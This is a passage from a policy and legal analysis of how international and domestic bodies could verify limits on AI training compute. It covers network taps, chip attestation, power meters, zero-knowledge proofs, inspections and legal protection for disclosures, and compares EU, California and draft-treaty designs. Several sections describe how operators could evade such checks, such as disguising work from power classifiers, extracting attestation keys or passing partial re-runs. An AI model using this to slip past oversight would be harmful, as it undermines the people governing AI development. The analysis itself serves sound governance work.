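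A match shows that the declared work took place and produced the declared model. It also lets the body measure how much computing the job requires, a figure the company could exaggerate to hide other work. Baker and colleagues list two related problems as unsolved: estimating the best utilisation a given job could achieve, and detecting code or data designed to pass a partial re-run. Rounding can also produce slightly different results when chips add the same numbers in a different order, so the body must either allow a margin of error or require software that fixes the order.

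Checkpoints, code and training data are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the secure cluster would report only whether the results matched. Both sides would have to believe that its reports are accurate and that it leaks nothing else. Scher and Thiergart call building such a cluster "a tall order".

### Taps, cable limits and power sensors

Cankaya's design puts network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, inside a data centre. As in the earlier proposal for recording a site's outside traffic, the verification body receives only hashes. The company keeps the traffic and must load the portions the body picks at random into an evaluation system with no outside connection. Machines there repeat the work and report the result in a form the parties agreed in advance, such as whether the chips were running an approved model.

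Cankaya wants this much detail because he doubts that totals are enough to catch covert development. A company could stay under a limit on operations and still use an approved model for a forbidden purpose. His taps would record what went into a model and what came out, so the body could check compliance with many rules without new equipment.

The design assumes that each side is a government working with all its companies, and that it would cheat or steal if it could do so undetected. The taps are therefore simple devices that nobody can reprogram, and the parties can compare hashes from several taps made by different suppliers. The company also receives a copy of everything a tap sends out, so it can recalculate the hashes and notice if the tap sends anything else.

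Cankaya thinks political and commercial acceptance will require the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 chips at about $30,000 each, 1% is $3 million. He also wants installation to take weeks or months. The system exists only as a working draft, and he describes its analysis of possible attacks as under-developed. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to prove from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only what its operator declared.

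Limiting the speed of connections between chips is simpler than analysing the data they carry. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous files, whereas the text sent to customers is very small. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, sending a two-terabyte update takes about four and a half hours, and a training run with 100,000 such exchanges would last 50 years. The same connection could carry tens of millions of words a second to customers.

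This method reveals nothing about the company's code or customers, and Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology. But a single group of 128 chips at 40% utilisation can perform 10^24 operations in about seven and a half months, so the groups have to be small enough for the limit. Distributed training methods that require less data exchange between groups would also weaken the method.

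#### Power as a check on the total

Electricity meters can show whether the declared jobs account for all the work. If those jobs should have used only 95% of the recorded energy, the other 5% could have powered about 5 × 10^23 operations in the example's month, or half of a forbidden run. The hidden work could be larger if it used energy more efficiently than the declared jobs.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a November preprint, derives a cautious upper limit on hidden computing from a site's power trace. It leaves open how tightly such sensors can constrain a deceptive operator. Power use reveals information about what chips are doing when nobody is disguising it, but software that classifies jobs from the chips' own readings becomes less accurate when operators disguise the work. Power readings expose less than network traffic does, though they still show when a company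 is busy and when its equipment fails.

### Chips that report on themselves

A chip can also produce its own evidence through attestation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains how this works on AMD's server processors, which are general-purpose chips, not AI chips. When protected software starts, the processor hashes it and signs a report of about one kilobyte with a key specific to that chip. A verifier fetches AMD's certificates, confirms that the signature came from genuine AMD hardware, and compares the hash with the expected value.

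The report proves that a real chip started with particular software. It does not show how long the chip ran or what data it processed, unless the software keeps a trustworthy log. The report can also identify the individual chip. Some cloud companies dislike this, so AMD offers a different key that leaves the identity out. A verification body would need the identity, because otherwise one chip could produce the reports for several.

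Attestation could also show roughly where a chip is. Servers at known locations would send it a challenge and time the signed reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip can be at most 300 km away. A thief who extracted the chip's signing key could send replies from somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem.

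A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. An auditor's program could examine company secrets there and release only its conclusion. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private material in such an environment and answers true-or-false questions about it. In tests that included incorrect source code as a control, the system distinguished compliant from non-compliant material. One version sends some of the data to an outside AI company for better analysis, so the inspected party must trust that company too.

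These methods depend on the chip's manufacturer. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report, existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. China would have to believe that Nvidia or AMD had not given American agencies a way into their chips. Attestation may be good enough for regulating companies at home well before it is good enough for an agreement between rival states.

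### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

According to an article in Lawfare, privacy-preserving computation promises that one party can run a program on its private data while another, seeing only the result, can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. A zero-knowledge proof, the principle behind the warhead test, does this with mathematics and does not require a trusted chip. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that such a proof must let an honest party convince an honest verifier of a true statement, stop a dishonest party from convincing the verifier of a false one, and reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

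To prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^25 operations, a company could first commit to its weights, code and data by giving the verification body a hash of each. It would then produce a proof that running this code on this data gives these weights within the limit. The proof covers only that run, so the body would still need compute accounting to rule out a second run on other chips.

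Zero-knowledge proofs require far too much computation for leading models. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call the extra work of producing a proof with existing systems "prohibitive", even for running a finished model. Proving how a model was trained is harder still. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one step for a model with a trillion weights would take nearly three years. More machines could share the work, but they would be unavailable for other uses. Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they become practical.

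### Switching chips off and inspecting sites

If an agreement requires some chips to stay unused, the verification body does not need to know what they could run. Inspectors would count the chips and watch the operator disconnect the power. They would then seal the racks and switches and install a meter and cameras. In use, 10,000 chips draw roughly 14 megawatts, including their servers and cooling, so even a simple meter would show whether most of them had started again. Inspectors would return periodically to check the seals and count the chips, much as Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa returned to the IRA's arms dumps.

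Verified shutdown reveals only where the chips are and how many there are, and it needs no new technology. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, so shutdown costs the owner a lot. The party can also break the seals and restart the chips within hours, so the other side would get a warning but little time to respond.

For chips that stay in use, on-site inspection supports nearly all the other methods, because somebody has to confirm that the taps are on the right cables, that the meters are on the right power lines, and that nobody has installed extra chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often make up for immature technology. But inspectors also see the site's layout, cooling, security and types of chip. Cankaya suggests that a company could insist on inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds, so that they watch one another.

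### The search for undeclared sites

None of these methods finds an undeclared data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, and groups them partly by how much access they need. Some, such as satellite imaging, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, while others, such as visits to data centres, need its permission.

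A site with 10,000 chips is hard to conceal because it uses as much electricity as a small town and releases nearly all of it as heat. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. But a site with 1,000 chips needs only about 1.4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while AI chips give off no comparable signal. Supply records therefore matter more than they do in nuclear inspections, and inspectors would use imagery and power data to decide which gaps in those records to investigate.

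Whistleblowers and interviews can fill some of the gaps. Interviewers might notice that two engineers give different accounts of the same month. Better lie detection could help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. National intelligence agencies can search without anyone's permission, though other countries have trouble checking what the agencies claim to have found.

Information from such searches can also lead to legal claims unrelated to the limit. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published thermal images indicating that xAI was running 33 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre without a permit for any of them. Two months later the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, announced that it intended to sue over air pollution. Legal protection for disclosures would not have helped xAI, because the evidence came from an aircraft rather than from the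 company.

### Filterability

An inspectorate can promise to ignore whatever it learns by accident, as the chemical weapons inspectors do. Daley argues that AI monitoring needs a stronger safeguard, which he calls filterability. The system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, both technically and institutionally. The inspected party should also be able to check what the monitors collected and kept, and whom they gave it to.

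Cankaya's taps meet part of this requirement, since the body receives only hashes and the company can check everything that leaves the tap. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the technical body would give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so that each could assess the other's compliance itself. Governments may prefer this because they would not have to trust the body's judgement, but the companies under inspection would have much less reason to welcome it.

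Filterability is useful only if someone can measure how much a system leaks. Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He still regards filterability as conjecture for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state.

Other researchers have calculated the most information that individual systems can leak. *Agentic Witnessing* restricts the number of questions, which limits leakage to about 80 bits a session, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking whether banks lend fairly, publishes a single bit for each pass-or-fail test, so observers learn at most T × k bits after T rounds of k tests. Testing five computing limits daily for a year would release at most 1,825 bits, far too few to reconstruct a model with a trillion weights, which contains 16 trillion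 bits at two bytes per weight.

However, a few bits can reveal a very sensitive fact. The earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so 49 bits can identify any one of them. An 80-bit session could in principle reveal the exact location of a secret data centre. The choice of questions matters as much as their number. If a verifier knows that a training run used between 10^24 and 10^27 operations and may ask whether it exceeded any figure he chooses, he can work out the size to within 1% with ten well-chosen questions. A filterable system would fix the threshold in advance and let him ask only once.

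#### Better analysis of the same data

Daley challenges the hope that technology will let verifiers learn more about compliance while intruding less, because the AI that detects a forbidden run can also draw other conclusions from harmless-looking records. A series of compliance reports may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst can combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. A government that keeps the records can analyse them again in five years with better tools, so the inspected party has to consider what future systems might infer.

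Daley expects a loop in which a party that fears such inferences provides less data, and the other side, now less certain about compliance, demands more access. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use the uncertainty to ask for a higher standard of proof.

The objection applies much more to stored records than to a yes-or-no answer, because analysts cannot extract information that the answer and its context do not contain. Deleting raw data and reporting less often reduce what analysts can learn. Daily reports on whether a large declared run is under way would show a rival when each run starts and stops, while quarterly reports on whether the company kept to the limit would give the rival only four yes-or-no answers a year.

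However, infrequent reports may reveal a violation too late to stop it. The example run of 10^25 operations took 30 days, so a quarterly report could arrive two months after it ended. Daley notes that detecting a run after the company has trained and copied the model provides information but is too late to serve as a warning. The body could check continuously but report immediately only if it found a violation, which would give compliant companies more privacy without delaying warnings.

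Hashes can also reveal information. A body that suspects a company of training on a particular public dataset could hash that dataset and check whether the result matches the company's hash. The company can prevent this by combining its data with a secret random number before hashing. Daley wants independent experts to test systems for such weaknesses, including what someone could learn by asking repeated questions or combining several sources. He accepts that some leakage will remain, and that no rule about the body's own data can stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

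### Efficiency gains and compute limits

A limit on computing operations restricts dangerous AI only indirectly. Arms control has often relied on similar substitutes. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) recounts that American and Soviet agreements concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers instead of warheads, partly because inspecting warheads could reveal their design. This worked reasonably well because warheads still needed something to carry them. A fixed limit on computing will probably become less effective over time, because AI models need less computing every year.

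Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If the trend has a halving time of h months, a limit L keeps the same practical effect after t months only if the parties reduce it to

L × 2^(−t/h).

If h is 8, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^23 after two years. A forbidden run would then need an eighth as many chip-hours. To rule out a run spread over a year at the data centre in the example, the body would have to verify about 99.9% of the chip-hours instead of about 99.2%. Companies can also improve a finished model by having it do more computing for each answer, which a limit on training does not cover.

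Daley replies that training compute is still a good warning sign for now, because a leading run needs so many chips and so much power that it produces evidence before anyone can use the model. He does not treat compute as a permanent measure of what a model can do, and he expects what is monitored to change with the technology. This is persuasive for an agreement under which states only have to give notice of large runs, but less so for one meant to stop a dangerous model from existing, since a smaller and less visible run may eventually be enough to produce it.

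Another response is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including methods for finding covert projects, monitoring high-risk organisations and checking what declared chips are used for. But research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre. Two people can develop a better algorithm on a whiteboard, and inspectors would need notes, messages and interviews to find out. Verification would therefore depend more on testimony, which is the kind of evidence that technical methods protect least.

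Falling limits also make old declarations riskier for the companies that made them. A company might truthfully declare a run of 8 × 10^23 operations while the limit is 10^24. If the limit has fallen below 8 × 10^23 two years later, the declaration would show regulators and litigants that the company owns a model it could no longer lawfully train. Protection for the declaration would have to last longer than the limit that applied when the company made it.

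### What still needs legal protection

Technical design can replace legal protection for information that the verification body never receives. If the body holds only hashes, its staff cannot leak the company's training data, and a court cannot get the data by ordering the body to hand over its files. This protection works in every country and survives a change of law, as the ban on testing paramilitary guns did in part.

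But Cankaya's design requires the company to store all the captured traffic for as long as the body may want to check it. That traffic could include training data, customers' questions and the models' answers, in more detail than a company might otherwise keep. A court in the company's own country could order it to produce the traffic in a copyright or privacy case, so the design could increase the company's legal exposure while making it safer from foreign spies. The hashes would make the traffic better evidence, because they show that nobody has altered it since the tap recorded it.

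A law could bar legal use of records that exist only for verification, as Congress did for companies' copies of their census reports. It would also have to let the company delete those records on a fixed date, despite any general duty to preserve evidence. The protection should not cover records the company would have kept anyway, because otherwise a company could shield ordinary business files from legal use by sending them through a tap.

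No technique can hide an unfavourable answer about compliance, because the system exists to produce that answer. A single bit showing that a company exceeded the limit may be the most damaging thing the company could disclose. Whether a regulator may use that bit to impose a fine is a legal question, and so is whether it may use what the company discloses to explain a failed check. If a hash does not match, the company may have to show that a faulty cable caused the error, and its maintenance records and emails might reveal other breaches.

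*When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* argues that if a check reveals only whether a claim is true, a company can no longer use its secrets as a reason to refuse. It would be fair to infer a violation from refusal if the check were also cheap, secure and free of legal consequences. At present, a company that has kept to the limit might still refuse because the check would create records that a litigant could demand. Protecting those records from legal use would help the verification body as well as the company, because refusal would then be more suspicious.

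Past training is the hardest to verify. Taps and attestation record nothing from before they are installed, so a body that begins work in 2028 cannot use them to find out what a company trained in 2026. It would have to rely on old logs and on the people who were there. An engineer might be able to tell the body that the company ran a second training job over the winter, and say who approved it and where the weights went. Limiting her to a true-or-false answer would remove most of the useful detail, since the body needs the names and dates to find the weights.

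Those details could also incriminate her or identify her to her employer. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty adds provisions on asylum for whistleblowers. But protection from retaliation does not by itself stop a prosecutor from charging her for her part in the run. If she signed the false declaration that omitted the run, then before she tells the body anything, she needs a rule on how the authorities may use her statement.

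## Verification bodies proposed or enacted for AI

There is not yet an international body that engineer could report the hidden run to. Researchers have proposed several, and the European Union and California have passed laws that provide for outside checks on AI companies. All of these designs give trade secrets some protection, but none stops a court or regulator from using what a company discloses.

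The most detailed international proposal, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would create a Coalition Technical Body to enforce limits on training in every member state. Daley sketches a more modest arrangement between the United States and China, in which a joint secretariat would check that each side had given notice of its largest training runs, with no cap on their size. Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and asked which could work for AI. Under one of them, adapted for AI, companies would file a confidential inventory of each data centre's hardware with a central authority.

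The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. In California, SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law. These auditors act as verification bodies when they check whether a developer has followed the safety framework that another California law requires it to publish.

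### Who appoints and pays the inspectors

The United States and China would control the Coalition Technical Body. At first they alone would sit on its Executive Council, which would fund the body, appoint its director-general for four years and be able to recall him. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the body's decisions. Other states could join debates by invitation but could vote only if the council admitted them as members. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both countries. But this arrangement would let the states with the most computing to hide choose the inspectors. By contrast, Britain and Ireland appointed the IICD to check armed groups that had no say over its budget or staff.

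Daley's secretariat would also answer to both governments. He does not set out voting rules, but he wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. That would leave fewer political decisions to make once the secretariat finds a breach. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She rates the feasibility of the hardware inventory as low because it depends on a central body with the power to demand reports.

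In California, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. An independent verification organization may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The other law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from assigning anyone who had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit during the previous 12 months. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job there for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them discuss one as soon as the audit ends. Auditors still have a commercial reason to be lenient, since a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time.

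No company has to hire an independent verification organization under SB 813, which the California State Senate describes as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency then has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organizations, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The first designation may therefore be a year or more away. Auditors do not have to register under AB 1405 until 2029.

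### What the inspectors would see

Under the draft treaty, any training run above 10^22 operations, which 16 H100 chips could reach in about a week, would need permission. Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether at 100 times that size. Before the run began, the state would give the body all the training code and data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The body could ask for checkpoints during the run and for the finished model.

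American and Chinese officials could therefore read code from companies in each other's countries. The draft requires supervision and a log of who looked at what, and it forbids inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. Inspectors could still remember what they read. The code should contain few surprises, because monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list, but the training data would still be worth stealing.

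The body would have less power over a site it only suspected. A challenge inspection would need consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours.

If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and both the host and the state that asked for the inspection would have to approve the team. No country would have to accept more than 20 visits a year. If intelligence agencies had flagged 60 suspicious sites in a country, and one of them hid a data centre, inspectors who chose at random would have a one-in-three chance of reaching it within the year. During the 24 hours, officials could search people and vehicles as they left. These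 searches should stop anyone from removing thousands of chips, but not from sending a two-terabyte file of weights over a cable. Scher and colleagues expect both countries' intelligence agencies to keep looking too, so they do not rely on challenge inspections alone.

Daley's secretariat would see much less. It would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request managed access only if the evidence suggested a violation. Scher and colleagues imagine that their treaty might grow out of a similarly limited arrangement. At an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual statements giving the purpose, hardware and data centre locations of their most consequential AI systems, but not the weights or algorithms.

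Krawec's inventory would list a data centre's chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. A reader could use it to estimate the site's capabilities, but not what the site had done.

The AI Act already requires companies to declare some of their computing. As adopted, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The AI Office can then demand documents. If these are not enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The threshold brings extra duties but does not limit the size of a training run.

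California's auditors see only what the company agrees to show them, but AB 1405 requires their report to describe any material gaps in their evidence or access. If a company refused to hand over the logs of one data centre, a reader of the full report would at least learn that the auditor had not seen them.

### Who learns of a breach

In California, possibly nobody outside the company sees the auditor's report. The auditor gives it to the company, and neither law requires the auditor to send it to the state or publish it. An independent verification organization must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at particular companies. A developer could commission an audit, learn that it had broken its own safety framework, and keep the report private. It could then publish the next report if that one was favourable,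 so a published pass is weak evidence of compliance.

The draft would have the Coalition Technical Body share everything with the United States and China, but under another clause inspectors would pass on to the Executive Council only what is relevant to the agreement. Those two countries would make up the council, so the clause would protect unrelated secrets only if inspectors also left them out of their reports to the body. The director-general could also publish detailed information about a model if he judged that this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

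A state that discovered a run above the limits would have to halt it and tell the body. If another state complained first, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include hacking, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, which makes little allowance for honest mistakes.

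The draft does not guarantee lighter treatment for a state that reports its own violation. Under the earlier model of disclosure, such a state would come forward only if discovery was almost certain and leaks would do it almost no harm. The council might be lenient in practice, as the IAEA's board was with Libya, but a government could not count on it. Daley prefers graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or suspending the parties' access to each other's markets. Parties that had already agreed on a scale of penalties could easily add a lower penalty for self-reporting.

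### Use in court and by regulators

SB 813 came closest to giving companies legal protection. As first amended to cover AI, the bill would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models as safe. A certified developer would have had an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage, so it could escape liability by proving that the model was certified at the time. Legislators later weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed the protection altogether.

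If a certified model gave a pharmacy the wrong dose and a patient was harmed, the patient would probably have lost her case under the affirmative defence, but under the presumption she could still have won by showing that the developer was careless. The law as signed, in the text CalMatters reproduces, provides only that an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" her case.

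Even the original defence would have done little for disclosure, because it rewarded companies for passing a check, and a company with bad news needs protection when it fails one. The defence might also have encouraged developers to look for a lenient certifier.

The final laws may make an audit legally riskier than no audit. A developer that mentions its audit in court should expect the patient's lawyers to request the whole report. AB 1405 requires the report to list the deficiencies the auditor found and, where appropriate, how to fix them. If the company had fixed nothing, the report would show that it knew about the fault and how to fix it. Neither law makes the report inadmissible. Regulators could use it too. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law requiring frontier developers to follow their published frameworks.

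AB 1405 does not expressly require auditors to keep a company's secrets. CalMatters' summary of an earlier version describes a ban on disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the signed text has no such clause. Accountants have a professional duty of confidentiality, but that duty does not defeat a subpoena. With other auditors, a company would have to rely on its contract.

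Some companies may ask their lawyers to commission the audit, hoping that a court will treat it as confidential legal material. Capital One tried something like this after its customers' data was stolen in a 2019 hack. The next year a federal court ordered the bank to give the investigators' report to customers who were suing, on the grounds that it would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

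The AI Act protects secrets more firmly, since Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data they strictly need. But the article also protects the conduct of criminal and administrative proceedings, and it does not affect any duty to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Article 78 does not prevent the Commission from relying on what the developer disclosed.

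EU law gives companies one protection they lack in the United States. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to hand over documents but not to give answers that admit a violation. The same principle would probably apply to questions from the AI Office, but it would not help a company whose own files proved the violation.

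#### Legal use under the international proposals

The draft treaty requires the body to protect commercial and state secrets but contains no rule about courts. It also requires each state to punish restricted AI research severely enough to deter it, and to provide a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. For example, a researcher working on medical software might find a way to train any model with a tenth of the computing. She is meant to report it, but the draft does not settle whether she could be punished for the work that led to it. American aviation regulators dealt with the same problem by waiving the penalty for inadvertent violations.

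People who hold undeclared chips would face a similar uncertainty. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy such chips, or let the owners keep them in monitored facilities, perhaps with subsidised electricity. They also suggest sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of chips. An owner who received an offer could not tell whether it came from the compensation programme or the police. A government using both methods would have to promise publicly not to prosecute anyone for having held chips that they sold through the official programme.

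Under Daley's plan, national law would require companies to keep tamper-evident records. These records would be strong evidence in court, but Daley does not discuss that use.

Krawec models another proposal on a scheme in which states voluntarily report more to the IAEA than their agreements require. AI developers would report incidents, known misuse and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. States send their reports to the IAEA, but she proposes that AI companies publish theirs. Courts, competitors and customers could then use them, so developers would have good reason to leave out anything embarrassing.

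The tool she considers most feasible is a public database of news, patents, research papers, shipping records and similar material, which would not require companies to provide anything. It is based on an IAEA system that collects new items twice a day. Such a database could make a strong legal protection less of an obstacle to enforcement. If the law barred derivative use, a database entry from March recording a shipment of chips would be good proof of an independent source, even if the company had described the same shipment to the verification body in April.

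### Employees who come forward

The draft treaty would protect individuals more than companies. It covers anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, and any relatives and associates put at risk as a result. States would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, imprisonment and "civil or criminal actions". Confidentiality agreements could not block a protected report, and the body would have to keep the person's identity secret unless disclosure was strictly necessary.

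This wording leaves unclear whether charging an engineer for her own work on a hidden training run would count as a forbidden criminal action. A clause making her statement inadmissible against her would give her some protection even if a court decided that the charge was not forbidden.

The draft also provides for American and Chinese officials to interview AI researchers, and for auditors from both countries to work inside high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government could oversee her interview to prevent misconduct. This might protect her from a bullying foreign inspector, but she would be unlikely to reveal a secret government project in front of one of that government's officials. The draft also provides for an anonymous reporting channel, which would suit her better. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but note that this may look like paying people to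 defect.

AB 1405 bars an auditing firm from silencing or punishing employees who tell the state that the firm has broken the Act, but it does not mention auditors who want to tell the attorney general that the AI company has broken the law. Those auditors would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, and the company might still bring a claim against them for breach of confidence.

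### How long the records last

Daley wants limits on how long the secretariat may keep data, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

The draft treaty sets no date for destroying records. A date would achieve little, because the United States and China would each have a copy of everything. Either could withdraw on 12 months' notice and keep years of the other's declarations. The IICD's inventory has stayed secret partly because it had a single custodian.

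California's auditors have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so the records of a 2029 audit would last until at least 2039. Californians usually have two years to sue over a personal injury. Someone injured by an audited model in 2036 could sue in 2038, when those records would still exist. Long retention makes it possible to check the auditor's work, but a company deciding whether to volunteer for an audit also has to consider claims that nobody can yet foresee.

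### The designs compared

The table covers the five arrangements. "Not specified" means that the proposal or law does not deal with the point.

| | Coalition Technical Body | Joint US-China secretariat | Hardware inventory authority | EU AI Office | California auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft treaty | Proposal | Proposal | In law | In law, but not yet operating |
| Who appoints it | US and China | Both governments | Not specified | European Commission | The company, from auditors the state registers or designates |
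| What it sees | Chips, code, data and models | Records of chip use, and sites on suspicion | Lists of equipment | Documents, models and source code | What the company provides |
| Who receives findings | US and China, in full | The parties, in limited form | The authority | The Commission | The company |
| Duty to report a breach | States must report runs above the limits | Consequences agreed in advance | Not specified | The Office belongs to the enforcer | None to the state |
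| Trade secrets | Duty of secrecy, but both governments see everything | Technical limits on what leaves the company | Confidential filing | Duty of secrecy | Redactions in filings with the state; otherwise by contract |
| Bar on legal use | None for declarations; whistleblowers have some protection | None | None | None | None |
| Records | No date for destruction | Limited retention | Not specified | Deleted when no longer needed | At least ten years |

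### Adding a rule of evidence

To give declarations the protection that paramilitary arms had in Northern Ireland, each member state would have to pass its own law, as Britain and Ireland did in 1997. A clause in the treaty would not be enough. The law would also have to cover the copies that governments received, or the US Justice Department could use the American copy of a Chinese company's register.

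The draft's 120-day deadline for registering chip clusters would be a convenient cut-off. A state could promise not to use a company's declaration against it for obtaining chips illegally or hiding them before the deadline, but could still fully punish any later concealment.

Owners would need separate protection from sudden rule changes. In an emergency, the director-general could change the size of cluster that owners must declare, and the change would last 30 days before it needed the council's approval. If he lowered the limit from 16 chips to 8, an owner of 12 would immediately be in breach. She would be unwise to declare them unless the law gave her time to do so and barred using her declaration as evidence that she was late.

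California's legislature could amend AB 1405 to protect audit reports in state court, but federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims. If a developer's share price fell after an accident, shareholders could sue under federal securities law and demand the audit report, even if the amendment prevented an injured patient from obtaining it in state court. Protecting the report in both courts would require an Act of Congress.

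## Hard cases for protecting AI disclosures

A legislature that wanted to protect a company's disclosure could keep it secret, make it inadmissible, also bar the use of evidence derived from it, or grant an amnesty. The best choice depends on what the company has to disclose. No AI verification body has applied any of these protections yet, so any recommendation must be inferred from other fields and from the incidents that AI companies made public in 2026.

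### A training run above the limit

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations from January 2028. In its first declaration, a company lists a run of 2 × 10^25 operations that it finished in 2026. The run did not break the agreement, and many constitutions forbid criminal punishment under a law passed after the conduct. The declaration is still risky because it may reveal violations of older laws, such as the use of smuggled chips or a failure to give the European Commission the notice that the AI Act requires for runs above 10^25 operations.

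If the declaration is only kept secret, competitors learn nothing from the verification body, but a prosecutor can demand the company's own copy. If the declaration is also inadmissible, the prosecutor can't use it in court, but it may still lead to the invoices for the chips. A bar on derivative use also excludes invoices found that way, and an amnesty protects the company even if a smuggler's testimony exposes the purchase. Each added protection helps the company more and puts prosecutors, and competitors who obeyed the export rules, at a greater disadvantage.

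For declarations made before a fixed deadline, a bar on derivative use seems the best of the four. The body needs an accurate starting list to check anything later, and the deadline limits the incentive for new violations. The legislature could add a narrow amnesty for possessing undeclared chips, like the 1997 amnesty for possessing guns.

A company might claim that a model completed after the deadline already existed before it. To prevent this, the body could require a hash of every existing model above the limit by the deadline. Nobody can calculate the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet, so a model completed later would be missing from the list and have no protection. If the company adapted a listed model afterwards, the hash would change. The company would then have to show the body where the new version came from by repeating some of the extra training.

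If the company carries out the same run in March 2028, secrecy alone would defeat the agreement, because the other parties need to know about the violation. If the declaration were merely inadmissible, regulators could still build a case from electricity bills and staff testimony. A bar on derivative use might prevent any prosecution, since investigators would struggle to prove that the declaration had not led them to those bills. An amnesty would let any company train a forbidden model and escape punishment by confessing. This would put companies and states that kept to the limit at a disadvantage, and, as in the deterrence model, each reduction in the penalty would weaken the deterrent against the next violation.

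A company that promptly reports a later violation should therefore gain at most a smaller fine, and it should have to give up the model. An opinion article in Independent Australia similarly recommends credit for organisations that report problems quickly and stronger consequences for those that suppress evidence. The engineers who carried out the run need more protection than their employer, because the body may depend on them to learn about the run. A bar on derivative use that applied only to cases against the engineers would let them speak, and regulators could still fine the company.

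Some violations will be honest mistakes. If a company plans a run of 9 × 10^23 operations assuming 40% utilisation, and its chips reach 47%, a run of the planned duration will exceed the limit by about 6%. The regulator could waive the fine if the company reports the mistake promptly, as American aviation regulators do for pilots.

### AI agents that entered other organisations' systems

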